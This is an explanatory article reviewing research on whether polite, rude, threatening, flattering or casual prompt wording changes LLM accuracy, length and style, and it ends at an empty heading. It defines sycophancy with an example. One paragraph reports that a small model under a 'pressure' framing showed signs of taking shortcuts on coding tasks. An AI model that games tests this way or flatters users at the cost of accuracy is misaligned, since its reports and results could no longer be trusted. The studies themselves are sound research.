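# How prompt tone and persona change large language model outputs: formal instructions compared with friendly conversational prompts

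## What are tone, register and persona in a prompt?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and a prompt is the text it is given to work from. The same request can be worded as a formal instruction, a chatty message, a bare command or an insult. Developers can also tell the model to answer in a certain manner, for example as a formal adviser or a cheerful friend. Researchers have tested whether such changes make a model more accurate, wordier, costlier to run or more inclined to agree with its user. Their results on accuracy conflict. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that rude prompts did better than polite ones, while in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) very rude prompts mostly did worse. Part of the difficulty is that "friendly", "polite" and "casual" name different properties of a text, so an experiment on one of them does not settle what the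 others do.

### How a model turns a prompt into a reply

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Each calculation uses the whole sequence so far, which is called the context. A "please" or a "hey" is therefore input in the same way as the question itself, and it can in principle shift the probabilities of every later token. Only experiments can show whether the shift is large enough to matter.

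Chat products arrange the context as a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. A user message comes from the person typing. A system prompt holds standing instructions from the developer who built the application, such as to answer only questions about a shop's products, and the model receives it before the user's message. OpenAI calls these instructions "developer" messages and reserves "system" for messages it adds itself. If the developer's and user's instructions conflict, the developer's normally take priority. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to these roles.

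A model often gives different replies to the same question because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but replies can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because of traffic on the server. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors and can change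 which of two nearly tied tokens comes out ahead. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were the same.

A single run, meaning one complete pass of a model through a test set, is weak evidence about how tone affects accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. With polite prompts, accuracy ranged from 88.25% to 89.65% across runs. The average gap between polite and rude prompts was only 0.34 percentage points, so a single run of each tone could have favored either one.

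### Tone, register, formality and warmth

Tone is the attitude a text shows its reader, which may be courteous, warm, curt or hostile. One word can set it. *Asking for help*, a linguistic study of requests, contrasts two German sentences in which a speaker wants money back. The sentences differ only in one word, which makes the first a threat ("bloß") and the second a request ("bitte", meaning "please").

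Register is the variety of language suited to a social setting, from formal to casual. A court filing and a text message to a friend differ in register even when they report the same event. Formality is how closely wording follows the conventions of official or academic prose, such as full sentences, standard spelling and "children" rather than "kids". Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out of Style* that linguists have no agreed definition of formality. In their experiments on question-answering systems, they measured it with an automatic classifier's score. Warmth is friendliness and concern for the reader.

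Formality and warmth can vary independently. "I hope that you are well, and I would be most grateful for your help" is formal and warm, while "Your previous answer was incompetent. Provide the correct figure" is formal and hostile. A casual message can also be warm ("hey, you're a lifesaver, can u check this") or rude ("wrong again, dummy"). If an experiment compares a formal, cold prompt with a casual, warm one, researchers cannot tell whether formality or warmth caused any difference in the outputs.

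Politeness cuts across both. The best-known account of it comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who compared English with Tamil and with Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, use the word broadly, for both "polite friendliness and polite formality". Their central idea is face, a person's public self-image. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face), and they want to be free from imposition (negative face). A request threatens the second, because it presses the hearer to do something. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, a later study that uses the theory, gives the weight of such a threat as a sum:

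W = P(H,S) + D(S,H) + R

P is the power that the hearer H has over the speaker S, D is the social distance between them, and R is the size of the imposition. The greater the threat, the more reason the speaker has to soften it. The softening should also fit the request. *Asking for help* gives the example of "Would you mind perhaps just telling me", which suits a question about someone's bank balance but sounds odd before a question about the time.

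A speaker who decides to ask can do so baldly, with added friendliness, with added deference, or by hinting. According to *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, most earlier research on polite robots has also drawn on this theory. Teaching material on a British academic website, eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, illustrates the options with someone stranded at a bus stop without money. The bald version is "Give me some money!" The friendly one begins "Be a pal", the deferential one begins "I'm sorry to trouble you", and the hint only mentions being out of cash. Unlike the bald version, the friendly and deferential ones promise repayment by asking for the money only until tomorrow, so even this teaching example changes the content of the request along with its tone.

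Linguists have disputed whether the theory holds in every culture, and it is a theory about people that doesn't predict how software behaves. For prompts, it is useful only for describing differences in wording. For example, two experiments on "politeness" may have tested quite different wording, one friendly and the other deferential.

### Two meanings of "persona"

Writers on prompts use "persona" in two senses. One is request style, the tone and register of the user's own message. The other is the assistant persona, a character or manner that someone tells the model to adopt in its replies, such as a patient tutor or a brisk lawyer. The two can differ within one conversation, as when a formal user asks for a casual assistant.

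An assistant persona is an instruction, so if a developer writes "answer warmly" and the replies become warmer, the model has done what the developer asked. A friendly greeting contains no instruction, so any change that follows it is a side effect. Persona instructions can have side effects too. In an example from OpenAI, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing.

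A system prompt's register is separate from any persona it sets. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) compared two registers, commands of the form "NEVER do X" and plain statements of the form "X: disabled". Mason draws on speech act theory, the idea of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle that saying something is also performing an act, such as ordering or promising. The two wordings are meant to have the same effect on the model's settings, but only the first is an order. Mason took the system prompt of the coding tool Claude Code in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish, and rewrote one of its instructions as a list of plain statements. After the rewrite, the variance between languages in how well four models followed that instruction fell by 81%. The evidence is thin (p = 0.045), and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for most of the effect. The study did not test politeness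 or warmth.

### One question in four versions

The four prompts below all ask for the boiling point of water at an altitude of 3,000 meters, which is about 90 °C. Each also contains something besides tone, as everyday prompts tend to.

| Version | Wording | What carries the tone | What adds an instruction or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal instruction | Kindly state, in degrees Celsius, the temperature at which water boils at an altitude of 3,000 meters. | "Kindly state" | "in degrees Celsius" fixes the unit |
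| Friendly message | Hi there! I'm cooking pasta in a mountain hut. Could you tell me the temperature at which water boils at an altitude of 3,000 meters? Thanks so much! | "Hi there!", "Could you tell me", "Thanks so much!" | "I'm cooking pasta in a mountain hut" gives a purpose |
| Curt command | Give the temperature at which water boils at an altitude of 3,000 meters. Number only. | The bare "Give", with no courtesy around it | "Number only" limits the reply |
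| Rude command | Give the temperature at which water boils at an altitude of 3,000 meters, you useless machine, and show your working. | "you useless machine" | "show your working" asks for an explanation |

The curt command is brief but contains no offensive words, so an experimenter could reasonably label it "neutral". The rude command insults the reader, which is different from leaving out "please".

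Most of the difficulty in comparing these prompts comes from the last column. "Show your working" will probably lengthen the reply, and on a harder question it might change the answer. An experimenter who compared the rude version with the curt one would then attribute the instruction's effect to the insult. The mention of pasta could prompt advice on cooking times. Without the material in the last column, the prompts come much closer to differing only in tone, but they still differ in length, and matching them properly takes further rules.

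### What can change in the reply

Most experiments report whether the reply is correct, which in this example means whether it gives about 90 °C. Another outcome is length, which affects cost when a provider charges by the token. The reply's style may also change, for instance by becoming more casual or apologetic. Researchers often measure style with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

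Agreement with the user is a separate matter. If the friendly message had ended "it's still 100, right?", a model might have confirmed the error. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and it differs from warmth. In an OpenAI example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI approves a reply that is full of praise but mentions the pattern, and rejects one that offers only praise. Finally, the model may refuse to answer. A refusal usually counts as an error on an accuracy test, even if the model would have answered correctly had the prompt been worded differently.

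Tone can change one outcome while barely affecting another. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, accuracy hardly differed between tones, but replies averaged about 1,366 tokens after polite prompts and 1,199 after rude ones. Scoring can also make a difference in style look like a difference in accuracy. Cao and colleagues used one measure, exact match, that accepts a reply only if it is identical to a reference answer, so a correct name inside a chatty sentence fails. They relied mainly on a looser measure, answer match, which looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply.

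### Prefix tests and rewrite tests

One of the two main ways experimenters vary request style is the prefix test, which puts a tone phrase before an unchanged question. Dobariya and Kumar prepared 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history in five tones, from very polite to very rude, for a total of 250 prompts. Because the wording of each question, or item, stays the same, the experimenter can make a paired comparison of the same item in two tones. This removes much of the influence of item difficulty, which is how likely a given model is to fail an item whatever the tone. The effect of tone may still depend on something else, such as the item or the model, which is called an interaction. Prefix tests are easy to run and tidy, but they are narrow because few real messages look like a stock phrase followed by an exam question.

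A rewrite test rewords the question itself. For each style they studied, Cao and colleagues drew 5,000 questions from each of four collections and had GPT-4o-mini write three versions of each question. In the less formal style, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Such rewrites are closer to how people write to chatbots, but they give the experimenter more to check because new wording can change a question's meaning.

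Studies of tone need a manipulation check, a test that the prompts differ in the intended tone and not in meaning. Cao and colleagues set thresholds for style and kept only rewrites that scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original. Annotators examined 250 of the rewritten questions and found that 94.67% kept the original answer. This is a good result, but about one question in twenty had a different answer, which matters if the tone effect is only a few points.

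A rewrite that keeps the same answer can still change more than one property of a prompt. The less formal version of the question about *Dolores Claiborne* was also friendlier and longer. On average, the less formal rewrites added nearly 14 tokens. One of the polite rewrites even changed what was being asked. The original was a search fragment ending "stored in animals in the form of", which calls for a single word, glycogen. The polite version asks how animals store complex carbohydrates, and a paragraph about the liver and muscles would answer that just as well.

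## Does a polite, friendly or rude prompt make the model more accurate?

A prompt's tone usually has little effect on accuracy. In most prefix tests, replacing polite wording with rude wording changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The direction of the change differs between models, and in one case it differed between two sessions with the same model. Larger losses occur mainly when older or smaller models receive insults, threats or extravagant flattery. Almost all of these experiments test politeness and hostility. Only a few come close to testing friendliness, and none tests formality on its own.

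### Eight levels of politeness

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) is the usual starting point for later papers. It tested instructions at eight levels of politeness, from 1 (rudest) to 8 (most polite), in English, Chinese and Japanese, on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The rudest prompt for multiple-choice questions included "Answer this question you scumbag!" Each level rewords the whole instruction, so the experiment changes more of the prompt than a test that only adds a prefix.

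Dobariya and Kumar quote GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice questions, which do not rise or fall steadily with politeness. The model scored 75.82% at the most polite level and 76.47% at the rudest. Its best score, 79.09%, came at level 4, and its worst, 73.86%, at level 3. If politeness drove accuracy, neighboring levels should have given similar scores. The gap of more than five points suggests that the difference came from something else in the wording or from chance.

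The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did worst at the rudest level, where the prompt was abusive. Across the other seven levels, GPT-3.5 scored between 57.14% and 60.02% and Llama 2 between 49.02% and 55.26%, and neither improved steadily with politeness. On these questions, the paper's best-known conclusion, that impolite prompts "often result in poor performance", depends heavily on one extreme prompt. The researchers also found that very polite wording did not guarantee better results and that the best level varied by language.

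### The same fifty questions, asked twice

The idea that rudeness helps comes mainly from a 50-question experiment that Dobariya and Kumar ran on GPT-4o in 2025. Very polite prompts began with prefixes such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" Very rude ones began with prefixes such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral prompts had no prefix. Every prompt told the model to reply with a single letter and not to explain. Average accuracy over ten runs in each tone rose with every step toward rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

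With 50 questions, each is worth two percentage points, so the whole effect amounts to two questions. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, supplied both the questions and the answers used for marking. The researchers found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones, but their significance test treated the ten runs as the sample. Repeating the same questions shows how consistent the model is on them, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

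Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o the same questions again in February 2026 and published the results in May.

| Tone | GPT-4o accuracy, 2025 paper | GPT-4o accuracy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral (no prefix) | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The steady rise did not recur. The gap between very polite and very rude prompts shrank from 4.0 points in 2025 to 0.4 in 2026, and neutral prompts now scored lowest. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023), even though both tests used the same questions and, at least in name, the same model.

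The neutral prompts contain no tone phrase, yet their average score fell by 1.8 points between the two sessions. None of the ten neutral runs in 2025 had scored below 82%. OpenAI may have changed the model it offers under the same name, or some setting may have differed. The change between sessions was about as large as the difference between tones, and ten runs in a single session could not have revealed it.

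The rerun added three models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones, a difference of four questions. Its answers to each prompt were the same in all ten runs, so they provide no more information than a single run. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 97.2% in every tone, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano at least 99.2%. Scores this high leave little room for tone to make a difference, though Dobariya and Kumar took them as a sign that more advanced models are "impervious to tones". In a later test with harder questions, tone did affect GPT-5-nano's accuracy.

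### Threats and flattery

The same paper includes a larger test with 570 questions from a standard collection called MMLU, ten from each of 57 subjects. Dobariya and Kumar added two extreme tones. The threatening prefixes included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The flattering ones, labeled sycophantic in the paper, told the model it was "never wrong". Each figure in the table is a percentage averaged over ten runs.

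| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 12.5 |

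Tone barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two smaller models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, each lost more than ten points in their worst tone, which was threatening for GPT-5-nano and flattering for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with threatening prompts. The effect of tone therefore depends on the model, which rules out a general rule such as "threats help". Tone can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5-nano beat GPT-4o by about a point with neutral prompts but trailed it by eight with threatening ones.

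Without the two extreme tones, the spreads shrink to 0.3 points for GPT-4o, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.4 for GPT-5-nano and 6.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The plain "polite" and "rude" prompts, which are closest to the choice an ordinary user faces, never differed by more than 1.3 points.

The accuracy losses on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite look real for these prompts. The model's answers never varied between runs, so the researchers compared them question by question instead of run by run. Out of 570 questions, the model answered 59 fewer correctly with flattery than with the neutral version, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with very rude wording. All three losses remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Accuracy with the polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts did not differ significantly from neutral.

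The cause of the losses is less clear. One of the flattering prefixes has 31 words, while "Please answer the following question" has five, so tone and length changed together. Scoring may also have contributed, because a reply that responds to the threat instead of choosing a letter may count as an error. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that threats divert the model into checking for policy violations, but they call this explanation speculative.

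Another problem is that only the neutral prompts have no prefix, so part of the apparent effect of tone may come from putting any extra sentence before the question. Of the four models, both OpenAI models had their highest accuracy without a prefix, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest.

Dobariya and Kumar also compared subjects and found significant tone effects in 39 of the 57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the most sensitive subjects, which included professional law and formal logic, accuracy differed by 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tones. Each subject had ten questions, so a gap of that size is about two questions. Dobariya and Kumar list this as a limitation.

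Letting the models reason before they answer may remove most of the large losses. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, the same two researchers asked these four models to work step by step, and the spreads were only 0.8 to 3.0 points. However, they also changed the prefixes, which could explain some of the difference.

### A test with 1,446 questions

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* reused the very polite and very rude prefixes from Dobariya and Kumar's first experiment on many more questions. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on three science subjects (anatomy, astronomy and college biology) and three from the humanities (US history, philosophy and professional law). They asked each model every question ten times in each of three tones.

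Their analysis also suited the problem better. For each question, they averaged the ten runs in each tone and took the difference between tones. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval from how much that difference varied across questions, and counted a result as significant if the interval excluded zero. Because the sample consists of questions rather than runs, the interval gives some idea of how tone would affect accuracy on other questions of the same kind.

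Six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones make 54 comparisons, and four were significant:

| Model | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Philosophy | Neutral beat very rude by 3.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | Philosophy | Neutral beat very polite by 2.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Philosophy | Neutral beat very rude by 3.2 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Professional law | Neutral beat very rude by 1.9 points |

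Even if tone had no effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance, or nearly three out of 54. The researchers did not correct for this, so four significant results are hardly more than chance would produce.

All four also compare a prompt with a prefix to one without. On philosophy questions, the polite and rude prefixes both lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which fits the idea that adding any sentence can reduce accuracy somewhat. Comparing very polite with very rude prompts is fairer because both prefixes are 11 words long. None of the 18 such comparisons within individual subjects was significant.

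Models tended to score lower with very rude prompts. Of the 36 comparisons that involve these prompts, 27 favored the other tone, five favored the very rude one and four were ties. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would be, because each very rude score appears in two comparisons and all three models answered the same questions.

The paper's summary places the significant effects in the humanities only, but its table of pooled results also has one in the sciences, where GPT-4o mini scored 1.39 points higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones (interval 0.09 to 2.69). In the humanities, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.44 points higher with very polite prompts and 1.94 points higher with neutral ones than with very rude ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect anywhere. Very rude prompts may therefore lower some models' accuracy by a point or two, but the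 evidence that humanities questions are especially sensitive is weak. Philosophy and law were also the two largest sets, with 311 and 500 questions, and small effects are easier to detect in large sets.

Some of the paper's figures contain errors. An average should be at the midpoint of its interval, but for Llama 4 Scout on anatomy, the table lists an average of +1.73 points and an interval from -3.25 to 3.75, whose midpoint is 0.25. The statistically significant results do not have this error.

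In the 50-question experiment, the insulting prefixes appeared to add four points over the very polite ones. On a test almost 30 times as large, with prefixes from the same list, the insult never gave a significant advantage. The larger test used different models, so it isn't a strict replication, but a rerun on GPT-4o had already failed to reproduce the original pattern.

### "Please" against "I order you"

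In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" with prompts that began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each wording. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to challenge people with doctorates. The command is blunt but not insulting, so the experiment tests politeness but not hostility.

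The researchers used three standards for passing a question, which required all 100, at least 90 or at least 51 of the model's 100 answers to be right. They compared "Please" with "I order you" for two models at each standard, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant: GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "Please" at the 51-answer standard. At the same standard, GPT-4o passed 4 points more questions with "I order you", though this could be chance (p = 0.065). GPT-4o's pass rates with the two phrases were identical at the 100-answer standard.

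An instruction about format made a larger difference. The standard prompt for this test ends with an instruction on how to phrase the answer. When the researchers removed only that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.

The effect of tone on single questions was very different from its average effect. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between "Please" and "I order you" on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The ten largest differences in each direction were all at least 22 points. Meincke and colleagues picked these out of 198 questions without correcting for the selection, but luck alone can't explain the largest, because the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points with 100 independent answers per wording.

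These swings are hard to use in practice, because nobody can tell in advance which questions will do better with "Please", and the gains and losses nearly cancel out across the whole test. They also may not reflect a big change in how the model handles the question. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so if two answers are almost tied, a slight change in wording could switch most of the hundred replies from one to the other.

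The experiment also does not show that politeness caused the changes in accuracy on individual questions. To test that, the researchers would have needed to compare two equally polite wordings, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Please answer the question below". If accuracy on individual questions changed by a similar amount, that would mean GPT-4o was reacting to changes in wording in general.

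### Friendliness, encouragement and emotion

None of the prefixes so far is especially friendly. "Would you be so kind" is courteous but rather formal, and the flattering prompts go far beyond what a friendly user would write. The closest is a prefix in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* in which the user says hello and hopes the model's day is going well. The researchers labeled it "very polite", and it mixes warmth with deference. Compared with a neutral prefix of similar length, it changed accuracy by -1.8 to +0.6 points across the four models.

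Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested emotional appeals in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They added one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones. The average scores in the same paper show much smaller gains. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the mean score over six models on the simpler tasks rose from 51.65 to 51.98, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96. On the harder tasks, where 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for a human expert, the mean rose from 10.16 to 10.61.

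On the simpler tasks, Li and colleagues get a gain of around 8% only by choosing the best of the 11 sentences for each task after seeing the scores (7% without worked examples and 9% with them). Choosing the best of 11 noisy scores tends to produce a gain even if none of the sentences has any effect. On the harder tasks, Llama 2 started at 0.06, so even a small improvement would be a large relative gain. The sentences also raise the stakes or express confidence in the model, which is different from being polite.

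*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found much smaller effects. The researchers had GPT-4o write short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and put them before questions from six test sets. One happy sentence was "Oh my god, this makes me so freaking happy!" The angry and disgusted ones could be mildly rude. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed by between -1.8 and +0.5 points across the 24 combinations of four models and six emotions. The happy sentences raised it on all four models, but by less than a quarter of a point each.

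The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Stronger wording made little difference. On medical questions, answers were only slightly less accurate overall with "I am extremely angry" than with "I am angry", and not consistently so.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This gave modest gains, but they were more reliable than those from using one emotion throughout. The result fits what Meincke and colleagues saw with "Please" and "I order you". Wording can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, even when the average effect is near zero. Training the program requires a large set of questions with known answers, which someone typing a question into a chatbot doesn't have.

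Rewording the question lowered accuracy more than adding a sentence to it. In the mathematics experiment, paraphrased versions of the emotional prompts scored 1.3 to 7.8 points below the original questions, and all four models did worse with every emotion. *TEMPER* (2026) reports similar losses from rewriting problems in emotional language. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the test set, and all 18 models did worse on two of the three sets. Larger models lost less, but even the most capable lost 2 to 4%. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language recovered accuracy, which suggests that the problems had kept their meaning.

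### How far the results apply to newer models

All the politeness experiments described here, including those published in 2026, used models from 2025 or earlier. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and two other older models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They report that polite prompts improved the average quality of replies by up to 11%. The best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential and indirect in Hindi, and assertive in Spanish. But they rated replies on eight qualities, including clarity, depth, toxicity and readability, and not on correctness, so the higher ratings may not mean that the replies were more accurate.

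Tone probably has smaller effects on the strongest current models, at least on questions like these. They get more of the questions right, which leaves less room for tone to matter, and they often reason at length before answering, which went along with small spreads in the step-by-step experiment. But GPT-5-nano looked unaffected on the easy set of 50 questions and then lost 11 points on the harder set. The same could happen to a stronger model on questions at the edge of its ability, which the studies here did not test.

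The evidence from the newer Qwen 3.5 family comes from a very small model and concerns emotional framing, not politeness. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested the 0.8-billion-parameter version on four tasks under eight framings, with five runs of each combination. The model passed every hidden test in 1 of 20 runs with a calm prompt, 5 of 20 with an encouraging one and 9 of 20 with a threatening one. Under a separate framing labeled "pressure", it passed in 5 of 20 runs but showed signs of taking shortcuts in 11. One or two of the four tasks could account for most of these differences, and a model this small is a poor guide to the behavior of much larger ones.

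## Does it matter if the whole request is written casually?

Casual wording does the most harm when a system has to search for documents before it answers. In the largest rewrite test, making questions less formal reduced the number of correct answers from such systems by 7% to 19%, depending on the question set. Accuracy barely changed for models that answered from memory. Other experiments found that emotional or hesitant messages altered models' medical advice, and that AI agents completed fewer tasks when simulated users put requests in their own words, but in both cases the rewriting changed more than the tone.

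### Casual questions in systems that search

Many products supplement the model's memory with outside information. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called a retriever finds relevant passages in a collection such as Wikipedia, and software adds them to the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested how well such systems handle different ways of asking the same question. Two of their four question collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions, contain short, tidy questions about people, places and things. The other two, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, come from real searches on Bing and Google.

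Besides the less formal versions, the researchers made versions of the questions that were more polite, harder to read or ungrammatical. The harder-to-read versions used long words and sentences. For example, a question about who stars in a new movie became one about an "upcoming cinematic production". The researchers made one set of ungrammatical versions by adding random typos and the other by translating the questions into Afrikaans and back.

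Nine freely downloadable models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions. Each model received the top five passages from one of two retrievers, Contriever or ModernBERT Embed. It also received two worked examples, one in the original style and one in the rewritten style.

The table shows the average loss in correct answers with ModernBERT, measured by answer match. The losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 45% correct counts as a 10% loss.

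| Rewrite | Average change in length (tokens) | PopQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | +13.7 | 11.9% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| More polite | +7.3 | 8.6% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Harder to read | +5.2 | 18.2% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| Typos | 0.0 | 20.6% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Translated and back | -0.3 | 33.9% | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.2% |

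Casual wording lowered performance more than polite wording did in every collection, and translation lowered it the most. Small differences between rows mean little because the researchers drew separate questions for most of the styles. Larger models did not handle casual questions much better. On PopQA, performance fell by 11.0% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and by 10.7% for the one with 72 billion.

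### How casual wording misdirects a search

Retrievers of this kind turn a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate a vector for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, they calculate its vector, rank the passages by how close their vectors are to it, and send only the top five to the model.

Every word in the question can change its vector. In the chatty question about *Dolores Claiborne*, words such as "Hey" and "kinda curious" have nothing to do with the novel, so they may move the vector farther from the passage that names Stephen King as the author. If that passage drops from fourth place to eighth, it won't be among the five passages the model receives. The model then has to answer from memory or from passages that may be about something else.

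The retrieval scores fit this account. With Contriever, the answer appeared in the top five passages for 25% of the original MS MARCO questions and 15% of the casual ones, a relative drop of 40%. ModernBERT's score dropped by 16% on the same collection. Across both retrievers and all four collections, casual rewrites lowered this score by about 17% on average and polite ones by 6%.

Many of the right passages were still retrieved but ranked lower. With ModernBERT on PopQA, casual wording reduced hits in the top five by 14% but hits in the top 100 by only 4%. A reranker, a second program that compares the question with each retrieved passage and reorders them, therefore recovers some of the loss. It improved retrieval by 16.6% for rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals, though retrieval was still better for the originals. Another remedy is to have a model draft an imaginary answer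 and search with that draft. This helped slightly with most kinds of rewrite but made retrieval 5.4% worse for the original questions.

On PopQA, the average loss across all kinds of rewrite was smaller for models without a retriever, at 10.8% compared with 22.5% for models with one. For casual rewrites alone, the models without a retriever lost almost nothing. Someone who asks a chatbot a short factual question therefore has little reason to write formally, unless the chatbot searches with the question exactly as typed. In many current products the model writes its own search query, which may remove the casual wording, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

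### How much of the loss comes from being casual?

The extra words in the casual rewrites may have caused some of the harm, regardless of their tone. But length can't explain all of the harm, because translation did the most damage without adding words.

Some rewrites also changed the question, casual ones more often than polite ones. On Natural Questions, annotators found that 10% of the casual versions they checked no longer had the original answer, while all of the polite ones did. The casual versions lost 10.5% of their correct answers on that collection, so altered questions could account for much of the loss. The estimate is rough because annotators checked only about 30 questions per style there.

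Part of the largest loss comes from how the answers were scored. Answer match can miss a correct answer that the model words differently, which may happen more often when the question is chatty. With casual wording, the largest Qwen model's score on MS MARCO fell 20.7% by answer match but only 4.1% when GPT-5-mini judged the answers. On PopQA the two drops were similar, at 10.7% and 11.8%, so casual wording seems to have made the answers worse there.

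The experiment also lacks a comparison with questions reworded in an equally formal style, which would show how much rewording alone hurts performance. Translation into Afrikaans and back comes closest, but it sometimes garbles names. For example, it turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", which would mislead a search regardless of tone.

### Questions of opinion

Tone might also affect answers that are neither right nor wrong. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, took 15 questions about values, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness, and rewrote each by hand in nine styles. Three of the styles concerned tone: conversational (informal and friendly), aggressive or authoritative (commanding, with little courtesy) and polite. GPT-4.1 answered every version, then rated from 0 to 5 how closely each answer matched its answer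 to the original question in meaning.

The average score was 3.39 for both the conversational and the aggressive versions, and 3.50 for the polite ones. A score in this range means that two answers share some points and differ on others. Changing only the layout of the question had a similar effect, with an average of 3.44. The researchers don't report a score for asking the original question twice, so ordinary variation between replies could explain much of the difference.

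They looked more closely at one question, which was to rank six values, including safety, equality and individual freedom. The original wording produced one ranking with reasons, while the aggressive version produced a different order and no reasons. The response to the conversational version gave several possible rankings and included a statement that the model had no opinions. The polite version also led to a discussion of different priorities instead of a single list. Models may well give bare answers to commands and longer discussions in response to courteous questions, but one question is not enough to establish that.

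### Medical questions in an emotional or hesitant style

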